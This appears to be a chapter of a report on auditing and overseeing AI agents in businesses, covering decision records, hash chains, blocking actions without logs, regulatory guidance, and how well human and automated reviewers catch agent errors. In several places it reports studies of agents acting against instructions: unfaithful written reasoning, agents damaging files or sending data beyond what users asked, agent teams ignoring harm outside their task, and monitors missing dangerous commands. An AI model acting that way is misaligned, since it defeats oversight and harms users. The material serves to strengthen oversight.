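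Public descriptions of agent systems are similarly lopsided. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action, and only two made clear how to recover from a bad one. The sample isn't representative because they chose sources with plenty of technical detail. A system may also have controls that the source describing it omits.

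Shi and DiFranzo recommend following a single action from the permission for it, through the checkpoint where somebody could stop it, to any repair or complaint afterwards. This requires recording when each step happened. If the manager approved the glove contract at 10:45, three minutes after it went out, an entry reading only "approved by manager" would not show that the approval came too late for anyone to stop it.

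### When several agents share a decision

Suppose the manager asks a planning agent to arrange next year's gloves, and the planner passes the negotiation to a second agent, which places the order. The ordering system's log may show only the second agent's account. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that existing permission software checks one caller, typically the most recent, and discards the other callers in the chain. An auditor can't tell whether the agent was using the manager's authority or a buyer's.

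Tallam proposes attaching the whole chain of delegation to every request and letting each link pass on only part of its authority. If the manager can approve up to $50,000 and authorizes the planner to approve up to $35,000, the negotiating agent cannot commit $40,000, even if its own account would allow it.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) names three problems that arise when agents share a decision. In decision diffusion, no single step is the decision. For example, one agent shortlists two suppliers, another drops one over delivery times, and a third accepts the remaining supplier's price. In evidence fragmentation, the records of those steps sit in different systems, often with different formats and deletion dates. In responsibility ambiguity, nobody can say who decided. A firm can reduce all three problems by giving the original request an identifier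 that every agent copies into its records, and by treating the step that commits the firm as the decision and linking its record to those of the earlier steps.

Evidence can also be lost when a rule acts on a model's output. In one of Solozobov's examples, a model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72, and the payment goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, investigators need records of the score, the threshold and the rule that applied. Without these records, they can't tell whether the model scored the payment badly or somebody set the threshold too high.

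### Fields for three kinds of decision

Every record needs an identifier, the time, the original request and the versions of the agent's model, instructions and tools. The other fields depend on the kind of decision. This selection of fields is a proposal that nobody has tested in practice.

| Question | Contract action | Compliance response | Long-horizon strategic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Terms accepted and the other party's reply | Alert closed, file released or letter sent | Recommendation, options rejected and final decision |
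| On what evidence? | Quotes and drafts as the agent received them | Sources consulted, including empty searches, and reasons for closing | Assumptions and dated forecasts |
| Under which policy and authority? | Agent's identity, person it acted for, signing limit and policy version | Procedure version, any score and threshold, and the reviewer's role | The question asked and who had the right to decide |
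| Who could have stopped it? | Approver, exact text approved and time of sending | Reviewer and what the reviewer opened | What people changed, and who disagreed |

The contract column largely follows Koch and Wellbrock's evidence list, given in the section on contracts. Part of the strategic column comes from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), which proposes a record of discussions among agents and people that includes the participants, the inputs they considered, their arguments, dissent and uncertainty, and the outcome. The column adds rejected options and dated forecasts to that record because a firm needs them to judge the advice later.

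A record for the glove contract could be as short as this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | C-118, 4 December 2026: one-year glove supply contract |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 3.1, acting for the purchasing manager |
| Authority | Signing limit $50,000; spending rule version 4, result "approval required" |
| Evidence | Three quotes, stored as received; approved supplier list as of 10:41 |
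| Terms accepted | $30,000 in total, to 31 December 2027; renews unless the firm gives 60 days' notice |
| Approval | Manager approved this exact text at 10:31 |
| Effect | Sent at 10:42; supplier accepted at 14:05 |

For the café owner's cash deposits, the record has to let a second analyst check the closure without asking the first:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | A-2041, 3 December 2026: alert closed |
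| Trigger | Cash deposits of $9,500, $9,800 and $9,600 in one week |
| Sources consulted | Three years of deposits and card sales, customer profile, two earlier alerts; news search found nothing relevant |
| Reason for closing | Cash deposits have stayed near $29,000 a week for three years, in line with card sales |
| Versions | Triage agent 2.4, with its model version; closing procedure 7 |
| Review | Agent recommended closure; analyst opened the deposit history and approved |

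The entry gives the analyst a figure to look up. "Activity consistent with profile" would be a much weaker reason because it would fit almost any closed alert.

The record for the plant closure has to be useful years later, when most people will remember their doubts in the light of how things turned out:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of two plants should the company close? |
| Agent's recommendation | The northern plant, unless closing it costs more than $12 million |
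| Assumptions | Closure costs $9 million; demand for the plant's main product keeps falling |
| Options rejected | Keep both plants (too expensive); sell the northern plant as a going concern (no buyer approached) |
| Dated forecasts | Industry sales of that product fall by at least 3% in 2027: 65%. Freight costs rise by over 10% by 30 June 2027: 30% |
| What people changed | The operations director raised the closure cost to $11 million |
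| Decision | Board approved by five votes to two; the dissenters doubted the demand forecast |

A reader of this record can see two weaknesses in the decision. The board rejected a sale without approaching a buyer, and the revised closure cost is only $1 million below the level that would change the recommendation.

### Testing the records question by question

A firm can fill in every field of a record and still be unable to answer an auditor's questions. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that evidence is sufficient because a log, signed token or other container for it exists. For example, a firewall log can prove that the firewall allowed an agent's call to a database, but not what the call did to the data.

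The Decision Evidence Maturity Model is Solozobov's method for avoiding this mistake. Under this model, whether the surviving evidence is sufficient depends on the question somebody is entitled to ask and the property of the decision that the question concerns. The same log may therefore be sufficient to establish which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

The method's software checks seven properties: the inputs, the policy, the identity and authority of whoever acted, the permission settings, the reasoning, the action and the state afterwards. A property scores 1 if the evidence fully establishes it, 0.5 by default if the evidence partly establishes it, and 0 if the evidence cannot establish it. The model's internal reasoning counts as "opaque" and also scores 1. Conflicting evidence has a separate verdict, with no scoring rule yet. Completeness is the sum of the scores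 divided by seven.

In the three coding incidents, public evidence fully established the identity and the action, partly established the inputs and the state afterwards, and did not establish the policy or the permission settings. If each item scores 1 when fully established, 0.5 when partly established and 0 when not established, then with the point for reasoning, completeness is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1)/7, or 57%.

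The point for reasoning is hard to justify in these incidents, because the limits on what the model was allowed to do were among the missing evidence. Solozobov awards it because those limits can substitute for an explanation of the model's choice. Without that point, completeness falls to 43%.

Solozobov also ran the software on 140 synthetic cases. A system of fixed rules scored 100%, and the agents scored as follows.

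| Design | Within one monitored system | Across several systems |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |

The pattern is plausible because an explicit approval helps show who was responsible, and a handover can lose that information. But Solozobov acknowledges that the results cannot confirm it, since the cases and the scoring software are both based on the assumption that evidence scatters in this way. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* uses a different list of six properties and finds none fully recoverable for agent systems. A percentage from either scheme is therefore a poor target for a firm.

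The model's five maturity levels are more useful for planning.

| Level | What the firm can do when somebody asks about a decision |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Staff search for evidence, which takes days or weeks |
| 2. Process-attested | Staff follow documented procedures but reconstruct the decision by hand, in hours or days |
| 3. Property-instrumented | Software has captured the properties as the agent ran, so reconstruction takes minutes or hours |
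| 4. Sufficiency-tested | The firm has already tried its records against a set of questions |
| 5. Continuously attested | Software monitors whether the records remain sufficient and raises an alarm if they do not |

A firm's overall level is its lowest level on any property the questions cover, because an average would hide a weakness. For example, a firm at level 4 for identity and level 2 for the basis of its decisions is at level 2 overall.

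A firm can reach level 4 without Solozobov's software. It can pick ten completed decisions at random, give the records to an employee who took no part in the decisions, and ask questions such as "Did the manager approve the price that the supplier received?" and "Which card-sales figures did the agent use?" Each wrong or missing answer points to a field that the firm should add or fix. This exercise is the best evidence a firm is likely to get about its own records, because Solozobov's method, Brömme's model and Tallam's architecture are all preprints, and none reports a test in a working company.

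### What a hash does not prove

Records are more convincing if nobody can quietly change them. The usual technique uses a hash, a short string that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ*₋₁ followed by record *i*),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If somebody changes the price in record 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

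An insider who controls the whole file could alter a record and recalculate all the later hashes. A firm can detect this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, because a rewritten chain would not match the copy held there. The agent's own account should be able to add records but not edit them, and the team that runs the agent should not hold the signing keys.

Brömme sets out what each of these mechanisms can support. The main ones are:

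| Mechanism | What it supports | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored record matches the original | That the original was true |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | When the event itself took place |
| Signature | Somebody used a particular key | That the signer was honest or had authority |
| Recorded approval | The firm recorded a specific approval | That the approver understood the consequences |
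| Logging software | An event passed through the logger | That every event did |

If the glove-buying agent uses the supplier's $3.40 draft price and records it as the approved quote, the hash will faithfully preserve the mistake.

To find missing records, Brömme suggests dividing the number of expected events that have a valid record by the total expected. That total must come from a source other than the log. If suppliers confirm 400 orders in a month and 396 of them have a decision record, coverage is 99%. A firm that counted orders from its own log would find 396 of 396 and miss the other four. Even at 100% coverage, a firm could miss orders that went out by a route it didn't know to count.

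### Blocking actions without a record

A stricter approach is to stop an agent from acting until its record is safely stored. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, November 2026) tests this with a system called Oathpost. Before each tool call, Oathpost checks the firm's policy, writes its decision to a hash chain in a database, and only then replies. If it cannot store the record, it returns an error, and the firm's settings determine whether the action is blocked ("fail-closed") or runs and leaves a marker showing that it had no decision ("fail-open").

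Shaw deliberately caused 13 kinds of failure, such as database crashes, network breaks and full disks, five times each. Five more runs without a failure brought the total to 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A separate checker compared every reply with the database and found that each reply had a record and that no request had two records.

To make sure the checker could detect a loss, Shaw also switched the database to a faster setting that confirms a record before it is safely on disk. Across five crashes, seven decisions disappeared after the software had received them. Every hash chain still passed verification, because the lost records were the newest and the remaining links were intact.

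The records show what Oathpost decided, which is not always what the agent did. In 287 cases, Oathpost stored a decision but no reply arrived. Another 4,548 replies came after the two-second limit, when the calling software had stopped waiting. Under fail-closed, those actions would not have run, although many are recorded as "allow". An auditor therefore also needs evidence of the action's effect, such as the supplier's acceptance in the glove record.

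Shaw then tested three of the failures with the software that runs or refuses an action. In 17,810 calls, including some without a failure, no fail-closed action ran without a recorded permission. Under fail-open, 65 actions ended up with both a decision and a marker for a missing decision, so a simple tally would count them twice.

The slowdown was modest for most business uses. At 20 decisions a second, half the replies arrived within 28 milliseconds, and storing the record took about 45% of the server's time. One customer's chain could typically handle 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of replies inside half a second, though the rate varied from 19.4 to 63.9 between repetitions. The typical rate is roughly 200,000 decisions an hour, far more than a purchasing department needs. The faster database setting, which risks losing records, raised it only to 59.6 a second, so a firm would gain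 almost nothing by using it. Distance from the database matters more than this setting. Shaw estimates that adding three milliseconds to each exchange with the database would roughly halve the maximum rate.

The greater drawback is that work stops when the record system fails. During the database crashes, more than 90% of requests got no decision. A firm might accept this for orders and data releases but let an agent keep searching quotes under fail-open. The firm also needs a way for a person to act manually, because a contract can renew while the agent is waiting for the database. Buyers should check the settings, since Oathpost's default is fail-open.

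All the tests ran on one laptop, and Shaw built both Oathpost and the checker. Five repetitions can show that the design works under these failures, but not that losses are extremely rare. The tests did not include power cuts or a dishonest administrator. Blocking also helps little with strategic advice, because a director can act on an agent's paper without the agent making a tool call that the software could stop.

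### What FINRA says about tracking agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, warns that complicated reasoning over several steps can make an agent's outcomes hard to trace or explain, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it says monitoring may include storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when.

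These are suggestions, and each firm decides which fields to record. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping still apply, whatever technology a firm uses. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 blog post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists kinds of agent that brokerage firms are starting to explore, including ones that monitor money-laundering alerts and execute trades. Ruppert states that the post creates no new requirements.

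FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A brokerage firm that followed this advice could let an agent prepare a payment but not make it, however good the firm's records were. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier.

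### Whether written reasoning explains a choice

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a stored copy of this text may not give the full reason for a decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the rates may have changed, but a firm can't assume that its own agent's written reasoning is complete.

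The test by Torres and colleagues on synthetic money-laundering alerts supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed a key piece of evidence, their system's stated reasons did not always change.

Solozobov avoids the problem by asking whether the agent stayed within its limits rather than why it made its choice. That is often enough for a contract, where an auditor mainly wants to know whether the price was right and the manager approved it. It is not enough for a closed alert, because an examiner will ask why it was closed, or for strategic advice, because the reasoning is much of what the board considers.

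A stated reason can justify a decision even if it did not cause it. If the café's deposits really have been steady for three years, closing the alert is reasonable whatever led the model to recommend it. But the cause matters for the next alert, because if the model actually relied on the café's address, it may also recommend closing an alert about a money launderer on the same street.

The record should keep the model's stated reason separate from the evidence a person has checked. It should also hold enough of the original inputs for the firm to rerun the case with one of them removed. The firm should run the case several times both with and without that input, since a model's answer can vary by chance. It should run these tests soon after an important decision, because the supplier may withdraw the model.

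### Privacy, disclosure and retention

A full log contains everything the agent read. For a data request, this could include other customers' emails, and for a money-laundering alert, notes that the bank is legally barred from disclosing. FINRA lists unintended storage and disclosure of sensitive data among the risks of agents. Under the GDPR, when a person asks for their data, the firm may also have to search its logs about that person.

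In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant records, including the agent's logs, unless an exception such as lawyer-client privilege applies. A glove supplier could then obtain a passage in which the agent wrote that the firm might have broken the contract, even if the agent had misread a clause. The firm still needs records, because without them it would have trouble proving that the manager approved the contract or that the supplier accepted its terms.

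It is better to keep the short decision record for a long time and the full log for much less time. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view, linked by a common identifier. An auditor might see the policy version and the permissions, while a customer sees only the action that affected them, who was responsible and how to challenge it.

A firm can delete sensitive content without breaking a hash chain if it keeps the content in a separate store and puts only its hash in the chain. A hash of something simple, such as a phone number, is easy to reverse by trying every possible number, so the software should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content. The remaining hash is evidence that a record existed, but doesn't reveal what it contained.

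A firm should keep a record for as long as somebody might question the decision. In most US states, a party to a sale of goods generally has four years after a breach to sue, so the firm should keep the record of the 2027 glove contract until at least the end of 2031. US banks must keep suspicious activity reports and their supporting documents for five years after filing, and the same period is sensible for closed alerts. The firm should keep the record of a strategic decision until it has scored the final forecast and reviewed the result. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, where it applies, is too short for any of these records.

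The firm should set deletion dates before any dispute begins and be able to suspend deletion. Once it expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant records, and forgetting to turn off automatic deletion can look like an attempt to destroy evidence.

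## Making human review effective

A decision record can show that a manager approved a contract at 10:31, but not whether the manager read it first. Approval protects a firm only if the reviewer has enough time, sees the relevant evidence, is competent to judge it, has the authority to refuse and can do so without penalty.

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose agents send one manager 500 requests a day and each needs 90 seconds, for a total of 12.5 hours. A manager who can spend five hours a day on approvals can handle 200, so the firm needs two and a half such managers or a way to take 300 requests out of the queue. If the requests were money-laundering alerts that took half an hour each, 500 a day would occupy more than 30 full-time analysts.

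Reviewers can face unofficial penalties for refusing approval. If site managers complain about every late order, but nobody traces a bad order back to its approver, the approver is better off saying yes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, appears to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface. Experiments on approval are less informative about such penalties than about the effects of time or evidence, because participants rarely have a colleague waiting for the goods.

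An approval screen should also offer "I can't tell", which sends the request to an expert. Reviewers may not use it much. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know and became more confident, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, so a firm should credit reviewers for a justified "I can't tell" rather than count it as a delay.

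### How many errors reviewers catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The company later measured it in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

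Anthropic was testing its own product, an automated check meant to replace these approvals. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

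Two experiments found higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases.

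| Experiment | How common errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 14% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 in 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 in 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

The experiments differ in many ways, but people caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest, and errors are usually rare in a real approval queue. The 70% catch rate in the earlier purchasing example may therefore be optimistic. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the $2,500 threshold would rise to about $12,900. Comparable measurements do not seem to exist for purchasing managers, anti-money-laundering analysts or company directors doing their normal work, so a firm has to measure its own reviewers' catch rates.

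Competence and incentives may partly explain why automation bias varies between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the studies with stronger bias used online workers who had no stake in the answer.

Some software developers admit that they don't read agents' requests carefully before approving them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approving requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures may understate the problem, because people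 tend to overstate their own care.

Usage data support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Experienced users interrupt the agent mid-task more often than new users do, but the data do not show how many of those interruptions prevented an error.

### Asking less often

Asking for fewer approvals to reduce fatigue can fail, as Yan's experiment shows. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

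The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the people who wrote them blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

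In a third group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, and people still approved 46% of them. Having fewer requests did not make people better at judging the ones that remained. But 18 requests in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, and a manager with 500 a day might benefit more from the filter.

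Human review may work better if people approve plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command. For the glove contract, a manager could approve the supplier, the terms and a $30,000 ceiling once, and software could then enforce them on every order.

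Firms can also add checkpoints in the middle of a long task. *When Should Users Check?* (Salerno et al., 2025) reports that its 48 participants preferred these to a single confirmation at the end. A firm would still need to test whether its reviewers catch more errors that way.

### Explaining what the reviewer is approving

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

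Hossain and colleagues tested how much the screen shown to reviewers affects human review. Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different screen. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

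| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to four more. The consequence statement saved time. Hossain and colleagues deliberately left out any verdict, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the instructions.

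Better screens may also lead to more wrong refusals. If the rates in the table held for 1,000 orders with 20 errors, reviewers using the last screen instead of the first would catch about six more errors and refuse about 57 more good orders. The actual increase in wrong refusals would probably be smaller, because people who expect few errors refuse less often.

A clearer display can also make reviewers overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. The final design, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed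 a modest gain in accuracy.

According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent has for its engineers, explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, it tells the engineer that it will copy the whole database, compress the copy and save it under the current date, and that the original will not change. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but must ask before editing them, running commands or fetching web pages. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project.

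An engineer learns far more from this explanation than from a line of code. But it leaves out who can open the backup folder, and a full copy of a customer database is a serious risk if the wrong people have access. The explanation is also the agent's own account, so if the agent has misunderstood its command, the explanation may repeat the mistake. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by building their statements from a separate record of what the agent had done.

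CodeBuddy also asks for approval again when a command looks suspicious, even if the engineer has approved that kind of command before. In IMDA's example, an engineer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version adds an instruction to write an unexpected file. Asking again closes a gap in standing approvals, provided the monitor recognises the change. In purchasing, a similar change would be new bank details on an order to a familiar supplier. IMDA does not report how often CodeBuddy catches such changes, so its account does not show how well the design works.

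### Planting errors to measure reviewers

IMDA suggests watching how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Both are easy to record, but a low override rate can mean a careless reviewer or a good agent. If 2% of orders contain errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of them refuses 14 orders in 1,000, and one who catches 35% refuses seven. A manager could not tell from those counts which reviewer was better without knowing the error rate.

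A company can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting some, as Anthropic did in its experiment. For example, a purchasing department could replace the approved quote with a draft price in one of every 100 requests. At 500 requests a day, this gives 50 planted errors in ten working days. If reviewers catch 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The software must block any planted order that a reviewer approves before it reaches a supplier.

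The planted errors should resemble real ones in kind and difficulty, and some should come late in the day. They should also be rare, because a reviewer who finds one in every ten requests will start looking for them. The firm also has to count the good orders that reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error. None of these experiments tested whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful, so the reason to plant them is to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Punishing individuals over the results would give reviewers a reason to refuse good orders.

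### Second reviewers and automated checks

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. Their results are unlikely to be independent, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next. The second reviewer may also check less carefully after seeing a colleague's approval, so the firm should hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided.

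Disagreement between reviewers can be informative. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers classified 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When two competent reviewers disagree about a contract, a more senior person should probably look at it.

Automated checks have better evidence behind them. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and did not get worse in long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Adding the testers' decisions to the check would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

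The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. When it could block actions, one agent caused a forbidden effect in 5% of runs, down from 43%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Anthropic's check initially missed 12% of attacks in a test, and 7% after improvements. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

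Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work.

When an AI agent prepares purchase orders, ordinary software should confirm the price, supplier and budget before a manager sees the order. This removes work that people do badly, but the remaining errors will be ones the software could not recognise, and the manager may assume that any order on the screen has already passed inspection. Errors planted to test the manager should therefore be ones the software would miss.

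### AI agents as reviewers

An AI reviewer does not get tired, but it may treat an error as outside its responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

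With Claude Mythos Preview, the agent teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from a test on a different task.

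The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and the power to change any part of it, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

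| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

For the last column, a language model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete system, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often, and when they saw a problem outside their own assignment, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Among runs that were alike in these respects, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This association doesn't prove cause, and it was much weaker for the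 news recommender. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and designed the two goals to conflict, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less. The results therefore partly reflect how teams weighed the goals, not just poor checking. The researchers also ran ten consulting tasks, in which an independent ethics lead raised the ethical quality score of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's. Another model assigned these scores.

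In a purchasing team, the closest equivalent would be one agent that is responsible for the finished order and checks its price, supplier and authority together. It should be able to stop an order but not rewrite one, because an agent that changes the terms needs another reviewer. Nobody has tested this arrangement in purchasing, so the firm should test the reviewing agent with planted errors, as it would a human reviewer. It should also try a reviewer built on a different model, since copies of the same model may miss the same errors.

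### Matching the review to the decision

For a contract, the reviewer should check authority and terms. Software can do the arithmetic and compare the text with the standard version, so the manager's screen for the glove contract needs to show only the $30,000 total, the signing limit, the automatic renewal and any unusual clause. The manager then decides whether the firm should be bound by those terms. A good planted error would be a notice period changed from 60 days to 90, because it tests whether the manager reads the clause or only the total.

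In compliance work, the reviewer has to look for missing evidence as well as check what is there. This is hard from an agent's own account of its work. In one task set by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent had to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. Five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant section. An analyst reviewing the café's alert should therefore see which accounts and dates the agent did not search. For some alerts, the analyst should also reach a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, because wrong suggestions strongly swayed the radiologists. The planted errors should include files with a suspicious transfer left out.

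Reviewers of strategic advice need to question its assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking what would happen if a key step changed felt more helpful to participants but reduced over-reliance less. Using both kinds of question brought no further benefit.

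The experiment used short writing tasks, which are very different from deciding whether to close a plant, but the method takes a board little effort. Before discussing the agent's paper, each director could write down the assumption most likely to be wrong and one option the paper leaves out, though the experiment did not test asking for a missing option.

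## Releasing an agent in stages and revising its limits

Before release, a firm can only guess how often an agent will make errors in live work, how many of them reviewers will catch and how long the rest will go unnoticed. Releasing the agent in stages lets the firm measure all three while mistakes still do little harm. The table shows a possible sequence for a purchasing agent, though nobody has tested the sequence as a whole.

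| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acceptance tests | Works on test cases in a copy of the firm's systems | No broken safety rule in any repeat, and an agreed score on the other cases | Purchasing manager, once the engineering lead confirms the results |
| 2. Shadow run | Handles real requests without any tool for acting, while buyers do the work as usual | An error rate based on cases an expert has checked | Purchasing manager |
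| 3. Action with approval | Acts once a person agrees | Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors, and a decision record for every order | Purchasing manager and an internal auditor |
| 4. Low-risk actions alone | Sends tier 1 orders within set limits | An error rate from sampled review that justifies the limits, and errors found within the agreed time | Finance director and an internal auditor |
| 5. Wider limits | Takes on larger orders or new kinds of action, one at a time | The same evidence again for each addition | Whoever could sign for the largest new commitment, and an internal auditor |

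The auditor signs from stage 3 onwards because the purchasing department benefits from the automation and should not be the only judge of it.

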